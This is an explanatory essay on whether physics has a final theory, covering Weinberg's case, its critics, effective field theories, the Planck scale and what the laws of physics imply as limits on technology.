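# A final theory of physics and the limits it would set on technology

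## What is a final theory, and how could it limit technology?

A final theory of physics would state fundamental laws that hold without exception and that no deeper theory explains. Nobody has such a theory, and much of the hope for one comes from past success in bringing different phenomena under the same laws. In the 17th century Isaac Newton showed that one law of gravity covers both falling stones and orbiting planets. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell brought electricity, magnetism and light under one set of equations, and a century later Sheldon Glashow, Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg did the same for electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Weinberg became the best-known advocate of the view that a final theory exists and that physicists might find it. Others think that every theory has a deeper one beneath it, or that nobody could ever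 know they had found the final one.

The dispute matters in practice because the laws of physics restrict what anyone can build. People who forecast what a civilization might do over millions of years (how far it could travel, how much energy it could get from a star, how much it could compute) usually take their limits from today's physics. If today's physics is not final, some of those limits may be wrong.

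A law of physics is fundamental if no deeper law explains it. Johannes Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses is not fundamental, because Newton explained it with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Albert Einstein then explained Newton's force as an approximation that works when gravity is weak and things move slowly. Chen (2023) uses this test in *Laws of Physics*, crediting Weinberg, and describes the fundamental laws together as the axioms of the final theory. Some philosophers hold that laws govern matter, and others that they only summarize what matter does. The disagreement matters little for technology because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains, both views imply that whatever contradicts a law of nature never happens at any time or place.

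### What today's theories cover

Most of current physics relies on two theories. The first, the Standard Model, is the quantum theory of all known particles and of every known force except gravity. CERN's *The Standard Model* lists six quarks, six leptons (including the electron), the particles that carry the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, and the Higgs boson. Physicists completed the theory in the 1970s and found the Higgs boson, the last of its particles to be detected, in 2012. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (Quevedo and Schachner, 2024) reports that the theory has passed thousands of experimental tests.

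General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity. Matter and energy curve space and time, and this curvature affects how everything moves. The theory covers planetary orbits, black holes, gravitational waves and the expansion of the universe. It is not a quantum theory, and nobody has found a way to fit it into the Standard Model's framework that works at every energy. How much that matters depends on the energy involved.

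Physicists measure the energy of single particles in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt, and a GeV is a billion electronvolts. The figures below for the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, come from CERN Courier. The others come from NIST, the US standards agency, and the physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021).

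| Process | Energy in eV |
|---|---|
| Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusing two hydrogen nuclei of the heavy kinds used in reactors | 1.8 × 10^7 |
| Colliding two protons in the Large Hadron Collider | 1.36 × 10^13 (about 10^4 GeV) |
| Planck energy | 1.22 × 10^28 (about 10^19 GeV) |

Chemistry happens at energies of a few electronvolts and nuclear reactions at millions of electronvolts. Particles with higher energy can resolve shorter distances. Dividing 2 × 10^-16 metres by a particle's energy in GeV gives roughly the distance it can resolve. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2020) gives the distance probed by the collider's most energetic collisions as about a billionth of the width of an atom. At the Planck energy, the same division gives 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, the Planck length. The Planck energy and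 Planck length define the Planck scale, at which gravity and quantum effects are equally important.

The Planck energy is about the chemical energy in a tank of petrol, but reaching it in an accelerator would mean putting that much energy into one collision between two particles. The best accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, falls short by a factor of nearly 10^15. It is now off for an upgrade and should restart in 2030, according to Physics World's *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has ‘exceeded every expectation’*. The upgrade will mainly increase the number of collisions and will hardly raise their energy.

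### Physics without the last layer

It may seem odd that physics works at all with so much of the scale unexplored. Water waves show why it does. In deep water a wave of length λ travels at a speed v given by

v² = gλ/2π + 2πσ/ρλ

where g is the acceleration of gravity, ρ the density of water and σ its surface tension. For a wave ten metres long the formula gives about four metres a second. Atoms appear nowhere in it. Surface tension does come from the attraction between molecules, but anyone can measure it with a wire ring and a balance, without knowing that molecules exist. Its effect also shrinks as waves get longer: at ten metres the second term is about three millionths of the first, while at 1.7 centimetres the two are equal. The formula fails altogether for ripples as short as the spacing between molecules, some ten billion times shorter than a ten-metre wave.

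An effective field theory applies the same idea to quantum fields. It is accurate below a stated energy, whatever the deeper laws above that energy are. To build one, physicists list the particles they can produce at the energies they care about and write down every interaction that the known symmetries permit. The list is infinite, but its terms can be grouped by increasing powers of E/M, where E is the energy of the process and M is the much higher energy at which unknown physics sets in. When E/M is small, a few terms give all the accuracy needed, and physicists measure their coefficients by experiment, just as they measure σ with the ring and balance. They don't need to know the deeper theory, and often wouldn't want to use it if they did. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) repeats a remark by the philosopher Porter Williams that only "deranged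 scientists" would compute ocean waves from the Standard Model, though in principle they could.

Gravity fits this pattern too. *Introduction to Effective Field Theory* shows that physicists can treat general relativity as a quantum theory and get sensible answers at low energies, so the common statement that quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible is too strong. The strength of gravity between two particles grows with their energy E roughly as (E/E_P)², where E_P is the Planck energy. At the Large Hadron Collider it is about 10^-30, far too small to notice. Near the Planck energy it approaches one, and *Les Houches Lectures on Effective Field Theories and Gravitational Radiation* explains that the calculation then violates unitarity, meaning that the probabilities of all possible outcomes no longer add up to one, so something must replace the theory at these energies. The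 conflict between quantum mechanics and general relativity therefore arises in places like the first instant of the Big Bang and the centres of black holes.

The Core Theory combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll argues that, whatever physicists discover next, it will stay accurate in the "everyday-life regime", his term for the energies, densities and temperatures that people normally encounter. The theory is incomplete because it does not explain what dark matter is or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter.

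Most physicists now regard the Standard Model as an effective theory as well. In *On the development of effective field theory* (2021), Weinberg put M between 10^15 and 10^18 GeV and counted the tiny masses of neutrinos, which the original Standard Model lacked, as a first visible correction from physics at that scale. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* describes all physical theories as effective. This is hardly controversial if it refers only to present theories, but it rules out a final theory if it refers to every theory anyone could ever find.

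### What a final theory would not have to be

People often use "final theory", "unified theory" and "theory of everything" interchangeably, which causes confusion. A unified theory describes several forces or kinds of matter within one framework, but it need not be final. The theory of Glashow, Salam and Weinberg unifies two forces, yet it is only part of the Standard Model, which presumably rests on deeper physics. *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (2026), a history of Weinberg's early work, describes how in the mid-1960s he arrived at a kind of field theory whose mathematical structure ruled it out as fundamental from the start. A theory could also be final without being unified, if the deepest laws were two or three unrelated principles that nothing further explains.

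A final theory would not predict everything either. Laws describe how things change, so a prediction also requires the initial state. Quantum mechanics, on the usual interpretation, gives only the probabilities of outcomes. Even with exact laws, the calculation may be infeasible. Physicists have had the equations for moving air since the 19th century, but weather forecasts still lose most of their value after about two weeks. Some classes of questions are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly in every case, and knowing the final laws would not change that. A final theory might not determine the properties of our universe. String theory, the best-known candidate, appears to allow a very large set of possible universes with different constants, which physicists call the landscape.

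A final theory would state the fundamental laws but would not list the machines they allow, so someone who knew the theory could still be ignorant of most of what it permits.

### How a law becomes a ceiling

Writers on the long-term future often discuss technological maturity, the state of a civilization with close to the greatest capabilities that physical law allows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009) is that if scientific and technological research does not effectively stop, civilization will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

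The phrase "physical laws and material constraints" combines two kinds of limit, and a civilization is also limited by what it knows how to do. All three limits apply to a trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun. The star is 4.2 light-years away and nothing can travel faster than light, so a probe needs at least 4.2 years to get there, as measured from Earth. Resources also limit the trip, because bringing a one-tonne probe to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10^20 joules, roughly what humanity uses in a year. Know-how is by far the tightest limit at present. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 192 kilometres a second while falling past the Sun, and at that speed the trip would take about 6,600 years.

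Know-how improves with research, and resources grow as a civilization spreads, though perhaps not without end. The laws of physics, however, do not change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction between projects that fail and projects that are doomed. Everyone who tried to build a powered flying machine failed for centuries, but the project was never doomed, whereas an attempt to push an object with mass past the speed of light is doomed.

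A ceiling, in what follows, is a limit on what any technology can do, such as a top speed or a greatest yield of energy from a given mass. Getting from a law to a ceiling takes some calculation. In special relativity an object of mass m moving at speed v has energy

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light, 299,792,458 metres a second. Bringing one kilogram from rest to 90% of c takes 1.2 × 10^17 joules. Getting it to 99% takes 5.5 × 10^17, and to 99.99% takes 6.3 × 10^18. As v approaches c the denominator goes to zero and the energy grows without limit, so no finite supply is ever enough. Better engines and more fuel bring the object closer to c, but never to it.

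That ceiling depends on the formula being right. Newton's physics has no such ceiling, because it gives the energy of motion as ½mv², so enough fuel could produce any speed. An engineer in 1800 who used the best physics available to work out the fastest possible vehicle would have concluded that there was no limit. Experiments have since confirmed the ceiling over a wide range of energies. By Newton's formula, a proton with an energy of 6.8 × 10^12 eV in the Large Hadron Collider would travel at about 120 times the speed of light, but it actually travels about three metres a second slower than light.

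The engineer's mistake was to treat the known laws as the actual laws. The known laws are those in today's tested theories, while the actual laws are whatever really holds, and the two may differ where nobody has tested. In Chen's account, each theory permits a set of possible histories of the universe, and this set matches the set of really possible histories only if the theory is the actual theory of the world. We can think of a ceiling as the highest value that some quantity reaches in any history in a set. A ceiling computed from the known laws is the highest value in the set those laws permit, and the set of really possible histories may have a different maximum.

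The actual laws of physics could be more or less restrictive than the ones we know. Relativity imposed a speed limit where Newton's physics had none. Nuclear physics, in contrast, revealed a much larger source of energy. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10^7 joules, and splitting the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases over a million times more, which nobody working from the chemistry of 1890 could have foreseen. Carroll allows that relativity may be only approximate, in which case the true top speed could differ from c under conditions that no experiment has reached. Whatever limits they set, the actual laws might also permit dangers that threaten a civilization's survival. The standard example is vacuum decay, a change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy matter as we know it.

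## Why did Weinberg expect a final theory, and what do his critics say?

Weinberg set out his case in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), which he wrote while lobbying the US Congress to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator that would have reached about three times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Congress cancelled the project a year later. Scientists answer a "why" question with a law, and anyone can then ask why that law holds. Weinberg observed that chains of such questions lead back to the same few laws wherever they begin, and he inferred that the chains probably end in laws that nothing deeper explains.

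### Where the "why" questions lead

Weinberg's example is a piece of chalk. Chalk is white because it reflects all visible colours about equally and absorbs hardly any of their light. Why does it absorb so little? Light comes in packets called photons, and photons of visible light carry between about 1.7 and 3.1 eV. An electron in calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, can absorb a photon only if the photon carries about 6 eV. Why does it take about 6 eV? Quantum mechanics determines which energies the electrons can have, given the charges and masses of the electrons and nuclei. Why do particles with those properties exist? The Standard Model gives part of the answer, and nobody knows the rest.

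Someone who began with the hardness of diamond or the brightness of the Sun would ask different questions at first but reach the same quantum mechanics and particles after a few steps. Weinberg called the links between laws "arrows of explanation". He thought their convergence was perhaps the most beautiful and most peculiar thing scientists had found (quoted in Dugger's 1993 review of the book).

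Weinberg meant this as a claim about nature, not as advice on how to do science. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, traces it to his defence of the collider in the 1980s and explains his later distinction between two kinds of reductionism. "Petty reductionism", which Weinberg rejected, is the view that knowing a system's parts is enough to understand the system. His own "grand reductionism" says that all scientific principles trace back to a few simple, universal laws. He could therefore agree that living things and economies have principles of their own, and still hold that physics ultimately explains why those principles are true. Castellani notes that critics have questioned what "explain" means here. Weinberg required only that the explanation exist in principle, not that anyone be able to deduce biology from particle physics, and it is hard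 to say how one would check whether it does.

In Weinberg's picture, the behaviour of small things generally explains the behaviour of large ones. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions whether it always does. Physicists have a procedure for turning a short-distance description of quantum fields into a long-distance one, and Adlam argues that it can nearly always be reversed. If so, the mathematics does not identify the short-distance description as the more fundamental one, and some small-scale behaviour might follow from constraints at larger scales. Adlam offers this only as a possibility. It would not refute grand reductionism, because everything could still depend on one set of laws, even if those laws were not about the smallest things.

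### Why should the questions end?

The step from "the chains converge" to "the chains end" is the weakest in the argument. The fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on converge to zero, but there is no last fraction. Similarly, every theory might be simpler than the one it explains without any theory being the simplest. The inference would work if each deeper theory had fewer independent principles than the one before, because the number of principles can't keep falling forever. But a deeper theory can have more of them. The Standard Model has about 19 numbers that only experiment can supply, whereas Newton's theory of gravity has one. Weinberg himself claimed only that an end "seems likely", in a sentence from the book quoted in Scientific American's *Profile of Steven Weinberg*.

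The philosopher Karl Popper, best known for the view that scientific theories must be open to refutation, saw no reason to believe in ultimate explanations. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, quotes him as saying that the more we learn about laws of nature, the less they look like self-explanatory truths. Each refuted theory has revealed a world that nobody had imagined, and Popper saw no reason for this to stop.

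In *Dreams*, Weinberg answered Popper by comparing physics to Arctic exploration. For centuries, everyone who sailed north found more sea and ice further north, and an explorer might have concluded that there was no North Pole or that nobody would ever reach it. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that physics has no end because it has not ended yet. It gives less support to Weinberg's own view, because the explorers knew the Earth was round and so had a separate reason to expect a pole, while nobody has a comparable reason to expect a final theory.

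The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing a collection of Weinberg's essays in 2010, called him a man of faith. Dyson thought Weinberg overrated the human mind. In Dyson's view, brains that evolved for making tools had done wonderfully well in the narrow field of mathematical physics, and Weinberg expected them to do equally well with nature as a whole. This is a serious objection to the claim that people could find a final theory, but one may exist even if nobody can find it. Dyson also said he found the idea of a final theory repugnant and preferred a universe of inexhaustible mysteries, though his preference is not evidence that the universe is like that. Weinberg would probably have accepted much of Dyson's criticism. The Scientific American profile describes him as well aware that his position was a belief he could not defend philosophically, and he wrote in *Dreams* that the final theory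 might be centuries away.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose separated these two questions in his 1993 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. He read Weinberg as saying without qualification that an ultimate theory exists, but as calling it only plausible that today's physicists might be able to find it. Penrose's own work conflicts with Weinberg's on a different point, the future of quantum mechanics. Weinberg used quantum mechanics as his main example of what a final theory would be like.

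### A theory too rigid to change

If the chain of explanations ends, one could still ask why it ends in these laws and not others. Weinberg admitted that it is hard to imagine principles that have no deeper explanation. He answered that the final theory would be "so rigid that it cannot be warped into some slightly different theory" without leading to absurdities such as infinite energies.

Newton's law of gravity is not rigid in this sense. The force between two bodies falls with distance r as 1/r², but nothing goes wrong mathematically if the exponent is slightly different. The astronomer Asaph Hall proposed such a change in 1894 to explain why Mercury's elliptical orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law can account for. If the force fell as 1/r^(2+δ), with δ very small, a nearly circular orbit would turn by about πδ radians on each circuit. Mercury makes about 415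 circuits a century, so the extra turning requires δ to be about 1.6 × 10^-7, and Hall suggested an exponent of 2.00000016. His law was mathematically consistent, but later measurements of the Moon's orbit ruled it out.

General relativity explains the extra turning of Mercury's orbit with no exponent to adjust, which makes it look far more rigid than Newton's law of gravity. Weinberg (1998) said the theory can seem almost logically inevitable, but he did not entirely trust that appearance. He used general relativity as an example of how reverence for a great theory stops physicists from reconsidering its place in a final one. Physicists who treat general relativity as an effective field theory add further terms to Einstein's equations.

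Weinberg expected quantum mechanics to be the one part of today's physics that would survive unchanged, because nobody had found a way to alter it that kept its successes and avoided absurdity. He had tried himself in the late 1980s by adding small nonlinear terms. Standard quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that if one state of a particle develops into A and another into B, then a combination of the two states develops into the same combination of A and B. The physicists Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski found that nonlinear terms of the kind Weinberg added can allow signals faster than light.

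Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of entangled particles, meaning that measurements on the two particles of a pair give correlated results. If Alice measures the spins of her particles along the vertical, half of Bob's particles will have spin up and half spin down. If she measures along the horizontal, half of his will have spin left and half spin right. In ordinary quantum mechanics, Bob cannot tell which measurement she made, because the two mixtures give the same statistics in every possible measurement, and linear development over time keeps them indistinguishable. A nonlinear term can affect the two mixtures differently, and Bob could then tell instantly, at any distance, which measurement Alice made.

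This is good evidence that quantum mechanics is hard to alter, but the argument also depends on relativity. Faster-than-light signals lead to absurdity only if relativity holds, because people could then send messages into their own past. Some alterations also avoid the problem. In 1986 the physicists GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber added rare random events that give particles definite positions, and they chose the probabilities so that nobody could use the events to send a signal. Their theory makes slightly different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments can test it, but making it fit with relativity has proved much harder.

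Weinberg later became less confident. *Steven Weinberg Glimpses the Promised Land* (Kordahl, 2019) quotes him as "not as sure as I once was about the future of quantum mechanics" and reports that he suggested the equations might need extra terms. In Science News' *Why quantum mechanics might need an overhaul*, he compared the unease about quantum mechanics with the early reaction to Newton's gravity, which many of Newton's contemporaries rejected as occult until its successes accumulated. The comparison could support either side, since Newton's theory overcame the objections but later turned out to be an approximation.

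Penrose has long thought that quantum mechanics must change. The theory describes a particle as a combination of several states, yet each measurement finds only one of them, and physicists disagree about why. Crowther (2025), in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, names Penrose as the most prominent of those who want a theory of quantum gravity to explain why measurements find only one state. Most researchers in the field take quantum mechanics as given and apply it to space and time. If Penrose is right, quantum mechanics, which is Weinberg's best example of a rigid theory, is a special case of a different theory.

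There are also objections to rigidity as a test. The physicist Vedral, in *The Principle of “No Minor Tweaking”*, points out that nobody knows what would count as the same amount of change in two different theories, or how to measure its effects. "Slightly different" therefore has no exact meaning, and a theory might resist all the changes people have tried but allow others. Peebles similarly doubts claims that a theory has no viable rival, because nobody can say how thoroughly physicists have searched the space of possible theories. Still, consistency sharply restricts theories of particles even where there are no data, according to a talk in PIRSA, the Perimeter Institute's archive of recorded seminars. Some string theorists hope that consistency allows only one theory.

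Baumgarten (2017), in *The Final Theory of Physics*, objects that a completely inevitable theory would be empty. If every feature of the final theory had to be as it is, the theory could not simply assume that space has three dimensions, because one could ask why it has three. It also could not contain a constant of nature that somebody had to measure. Only trivial starting points would be left, so Baumgarten concludes that the theory would be a tautology.

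This argument works against a stronger claim than Weinberg made, since he did not expect anyone to deduce the final theory from pure mathematics. In *Dreams* he compared it to fine porcelain, which shatters if anyone tries to bend it. Such a theory would explain why the truth is not slightly different, but Weinberg accepted that it would not explain why the truth isn't something else altogether. For example, a universe of particles obeying Newton's laws is logically consistent, and we know only from observation that we don't live in it.

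### An endless tower of theories

The historians and philosophers of physics Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber gave the best-known argument against a final theory in 1993. They started from the success of effective field theories. Enrico Fermi's theory of the 1930s, for example, describes the radioactive decay of nuclei well, although it leaves out the W particle that causes the decay. The W has a mass of about 80 GeV. As energies approach that value, Fermi's theory fails and physicists need the theory of Glashow, Salam and Weinberg. Cao and Schweber expected such replacements to continue, producing "an endless tower of theories", none of them fundamental.

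They had a reason beyond extrapolation, which Crowther sets out in *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014). Quantum field theory describes fields at exact points of space. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, events confined to a point can involve unlimited energy, which is always enough to create heavier particles that the theory has left out. Another theory could therefore lie beyond any that physicists reach.

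Castellani replies that the success of effective field theories implies nothing about whether a final theory exists. The next theory might be another effective one, a field theory that holds at every energy, or something that is not a field theory at all. This reply seems right, because effective theories succeed by being insensitive to the deeper laws, so their success cannot show whether those laws have still deeper ones beneath them. Crowther's example is the Josephson effect, a current that flows between two superconductors through a thin barrier. The standard theory of superconductors ignores most of the forces between electrons, yet it predicts the effect to within parts per million, because any theory with the same pattern of broken symmetry makes the same prediction.

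Crowther accepts that, within the effective approach, the tower of theories has no end. But quantum field theory may itself be only approximate. If so, its assumption about exact points may fail at some energy, and the argument for an endless tower would then fail too. Crowther therefore recommends staying neutral on whether there is a final theory.

Some field theories also show no sign of needing a replacement. In quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, the force between quarks weakens as the energy rises, and the equations give sensible answers at any energy. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge, does break down, but only at about 10^286 eV, far above the Planck energy of 10^28 eV, according to Crowther and Linnemann (2017) in *Renormalizability, fundamentality and a final theory*. The tower could therefore stop at a field theory that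 works at every energy, but they point out that nobody could tell from the theory alone that it had stopped.

### A patchwork of laws

Popper, Cao and Schweber doubt that explanation has a last layer. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that the laws we already have are universal. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argues that laws form a patchwork, each true only in its own conditions. Most of the evidence for the laws of physics comes from shielded, carefully arranged situations such as laboratory experiments, or from naturally simple ones such as the solar system. Physicists can predict how a steel ball will fall, but they have no model that predicts where a banknote will land after the wind has blown it across a city square. Cartwright argues that success with the ball gives no good reason to believe that Newton's laws fully determine what the note does, though she does not claim that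 the note breaks them.

The usual reply is that the laws can hold even when the calculation is too hard. Air and paper consist of particles that obey the Standard Model in every test, and nobody has found new forces that act on them only outside the laboratory. Peebles makes a similar case against Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who also thought of the sciences as plural. By the 1870s astronomers had measured the speed of light from the motions of planets and moons, and others had measured it in the laboratory or inferred it from experiments on electricity. The methods had almost nothing in common, yet their results agreed, which would be a strange coincidence if each method worked in a domain with its own laws.

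This evidence makes universal laws much more plausible than a patchwork, but it does not prove them. Peebles says that where a situation is too complicated to test, nobody knows for sure that the theory is a good approximation. This matters for technology because engineers build new, untested arrangements. On Cartwright's view, a limit on technology derived from relativity would be reliable in conditions like those of past experiments and a guess anywhere else.

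Stephen Hawking suggested a milder kind of patchwork, in which physics would only ever have several approximate theories that agree wherever they overlap. Kordahl reports that Weinberg rejected this too. In *When do we stop digging?*, a paper on what makes a theory fundamental, Crowther argues that a patchwork could not be a satisfactory end to physics. If there were gaps between the theories, physicists would look for laws to fill them. If two theories described the same thing differently, physicists would ask which was more fundamental. If the theories fitted together perfectly, physicists could combine them into a single theory, though not a unified one. Cartwright could reply that some of the gaps may have no law to find.

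### Does the tower stop at the Planck length?

Many physicists expect the tower to stop, or at least change character, at the Planck length. Their argument combines a length from quantum mechanics with one from general relativity.

The quantum length is the Compton wavelength, ħ/mc, where m is a particle's mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Confining a particle more tightly than this takes enough energy to create another particle of the same kind, so its position has no clear meaning at shorter distances. The other length is the gravitational radius, Gm/c², where G is Newton's constant. It is roughly the size to which a mass must be squeezed to become a black hole. As the mass grows, the Compton wavelength shrinks and the gravitational radius increases.

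| Object | Mass (kg) | Compton wavelength (m) | Gravitational radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 9.1 × 10^-31 | 3.9 × 10^-13 | 6.8 × 10^-58 |
| Proton | 1.7 × 10^-27 | 2.1 × 10^-16 | 1.2 × 10^-54 |
| Planck mass | 2.2 × 10^-8 | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 1.6 × 10^-35 |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^-68 | 4.4 × 10^-3 |

For an electron the gravitational radius is far too small to matter, and for the Earth the Compton wavelength is. The mass at which both matter equally comes from setting the two lengths equal:

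ħ/mc = Gm/c²

Multiplying both sides by mc²/G gives m² = ħc/G, so

m = √(ħc/G) ≈ 2.2 × 10^-8 kg

This is the Planck mass, about the mass of a small grain of sand. Multiplying it by c² gives the Planck energy, and putting it into either formula for length gives the Planck length, √(ħG/c³). The exact radius of a non-rotating black hole is 2Gm/c², but using that would change these figures by a factor of √2, which doesn't affect the argument.

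Seeing details of size d takes a particle with an energy of about ħc/d. That much energy has a gravitational radius of about ħG/(c³d), which is larger than d whenever d is smaller than the Planck length. The collision meant to reveal the detail would then form a black hole around it, and using more energy would only make the black hole bigger. At ten times the Planck energy, the particle's wavelength is a tenth of the Planck length, but the gravitational radius is ten times the Planck length. If this is right, no possible microscope could resolve details smaller than about the Planck length, and a series of theories describing ever shorter distances must end.

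The derivation proves that the two theories cannot both be used in the ordinary way at the Planck scale, where each makes the other's effects too large to ignore, but it does not prove that a shortest length exists. It assumes that both theories still hold at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator, and Crowther and Linnemann warn against trusting claims about the "end of physics" that depend on extrapolating them that far.

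They recall that in the 1930s and 1940s Heisenberg believed in a shortest length of about 10^-13 metres, partly because of problems with Fermi's theory of radioactive decay. The problems were real, but they were signs that Fermi's theory needed replacing. The Large Hadron Collider now probes distances about a million times shorter. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks physicists are not repeating Heisenberg's mistake with the Planck length, because several different arguments point to a shortest length there. Crowther and Linnemann find the lesson of Heisenberg's case more persuasive than those arguments. They add that general relativity might remain usable beyond the Planck scale if the strength of gravity levels off at high energies.

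A shortest length is easiest to picture as the spacing of a grid that fills space, but such a grid conflicts with relativity because it would be at rest relative to some observers and moving relative to others. Observations have almost ruled out effects of that kind, so researchers who want space to come in smallest pieces need a subtler arrangement than a simple grid.

Even if physicists proved that there is a shortest length, Weinberg's question would stay open, because explanations don't always have to appeal to smaller things. Crowther notes that distance may stop making sense at some point, and that there could still be a more fundamental theory beyond that point, though it would not be a theory of shorter distances. A theory of quantum gravity that worked perfectly at the Planck scale might therefore have a deeper explanation. Crowther also says in a 2025 book that the field aims for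 a theory that covers the situations where quantum mechanics and gravity both matter, and that this theory does not have to be final.

### Could a theory show that it is final?

In *When do we stop digging?*, Crowther approaches finality by asking why physicists do not regard their present theories as fundamental. Crowther then reverses these reasons to get nine conditions that a fundamental theory would have to meet.

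| A fundamental theory would have to | Where present physics falls short |
|---|---|
| Give predictions at every energy | The quantum version of general relativity fails near the Planck energy |
| Be exactly solvable | Most Standard Model predictions rely on approximations |
| Not depend on delicately adjusted high-energy values | The mass of the Higgs boson seems to |
| Trace all phenomena to one origin | The Standard Model has several separate kinds of field |
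| Be a single theory | Physics uses the Standard Model and general relativity |
| Be mathematically consistent | General relativity breaks down inside black holes |
| Describe everything at the deepest level exactly once | No tested theory covers the Planck scale |
| Take no fixed background structure for granted | The Standard Model assumes a fixed space and time |
| Make clear how measurements give definite results | Physicists still dispute this for quantum mechanics |

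Meeting one of these conditions is not enough. Newton's laws give predictions for objects of every size and speed, but the predictions are wrong for very small objects and very fast ones. Crowther argues that a theory that met all nine would still not be provably final, but that the burden of proof would shift. At present, anyone who says there is deeper physics can point to a long list of things left unexplained. If nothing on the list remained, a doubter would have to say what was missing, and would either have no good answer or have found a tenth condition.

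This seems a sensible rule for deciding when to stop looking, but it depends on how good the list is. Crowther acknowledges that the conditions reflect what particle physicists now believe and that some are hard to justify. For instance, it is not obvious why a world that looks so diverse should have a single origin, and a growing number of physicists reject the condition about delicately adjusted values. The list may also be incomplete. Nobody in 1850 would have required a theory to do without a fixed space and time, or to explain how measurements give definite results, because those demands came later, from general relativity and quantum mechanics. Future theories may likewise add conditions that physicists today would not think to include.

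Weinberg told the Scientific American interviewer that physicists could never prove a theory final in the way that mathematicians prove theorems. But he thought they would eventually stop questioning a theory that accounted for the masses of all the particles and the strengths of all the forces. A single reliable experiment that contradicts a theory shows that it is not final, but no number of successful tests can show that it is, because it could still fail under conditions nobody has tried.

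Physicists might also stop questioning a theory for worse reasons. When Weinberg published *Dreams*, he still hoped for the Superconducting Super Collider. By the time of the late essays that Kordahl reviews, he feared that the search for fundamental laws might halt because no government would pay for a bigger machine. *On the Concept of Law in Physics* (2013) describes a similar outcome, where experiments become too slow to decide between rival candidates. Baumgarten would call the result a last theory rather than a final one. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), Hossenfelder argues that nobody can tell from the inside whether physics has reached a fundamental limit or has only stopped making progress.

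## Is physics converging on one theory now?

The unifications from Newton to Glashow, Salam and Weinberg are the best evidence of convergence, and they did not make the older theories useless. Engineers still use Newton's laws to send spacecraft to the planets. A successful new theory usually contains the old one as a limiting case, meaning that its equations turn into the old ones when some quantity is very small or very large. When an object's speed v is much less than the speed of light c, relativity's formula for energy becomes

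E ≈ mc² + ½mv² + (3/8)mv⁴/c²

The first term is the object's energy at rest, and the second is Newton's energy of motion. The third is relativity's main correction, which is ¾v²/c² times Newton's term. That ratio is about five parts in 10^13 for an airliner, and only three parts in ten million even for the Parker Solar Probe at its fastest.

Peebles describes electromagnetism in the same way. By the 1930s Maxwell's equations had passed tests in technologies from ocean telegraph cables to electric streetcars, but they failed for atoms. Quantum electrodynamics worked for atoms and contains Maxwell's theory as a limit. The electroweak theory of Glashow, Salam and Weinberg contains quantum electrodynamics. Peebles works on the assumption that such steps lead towards a single physical reality, though perhaps nobody will ever know it completely.

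This history is a good reason to expect future theories to agree with today's wherever today's have passed precise tests. It is much weaker evidence for a final theory, because each theory in Cao and Schweber's endless tower would also contain the one before it as a limit.

Unification has also become less complete, and it has since stalled. Maxwell's theory made one constant redundant, since the speed of light follows from measurements on electric charges and currents. The electroweak theory still needs two independent numbers for the strengths of the forces it joins. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Glashow proposed the obvious next step, a theory that also included the strong force. It implied that protons decay, with an average lifetime of very roughly 10^31 years. Physicists have looked for such decays since 1996 in Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water under a Japanese mountain,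 and have found none. The lifetime for the decay the theory favours must therefore be above 10^34 years. More complicated versions of the theory have not been ruled out, but no unification proposed since then has passed an experimental test of its own.

### Announcements of the end

In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson told an audience in Chicago that most of the great underlying principles of physics were probably already established, and that future discoveries would lie in "the sixth place of decimals". Physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron within the next three years, and quantum theory began in 1900. Michelson's own 1887 experiment with Edward Morley had already failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and relativity later explained why. In *The sounds of science* ('t Hooft, Phillips and colleagues, 2024),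 the physicist William Phillips calls it a legend that physicists in general thought their subject was nearly complete, though he is sure that some well-known ones did.

In his 1980 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?*, Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. His candidate was N = 8 supergravity, which most theorists dropped a few years later in favour of string theory. By 2002 he no longer expected a complete theory that anyone could state in a finite number of principles.

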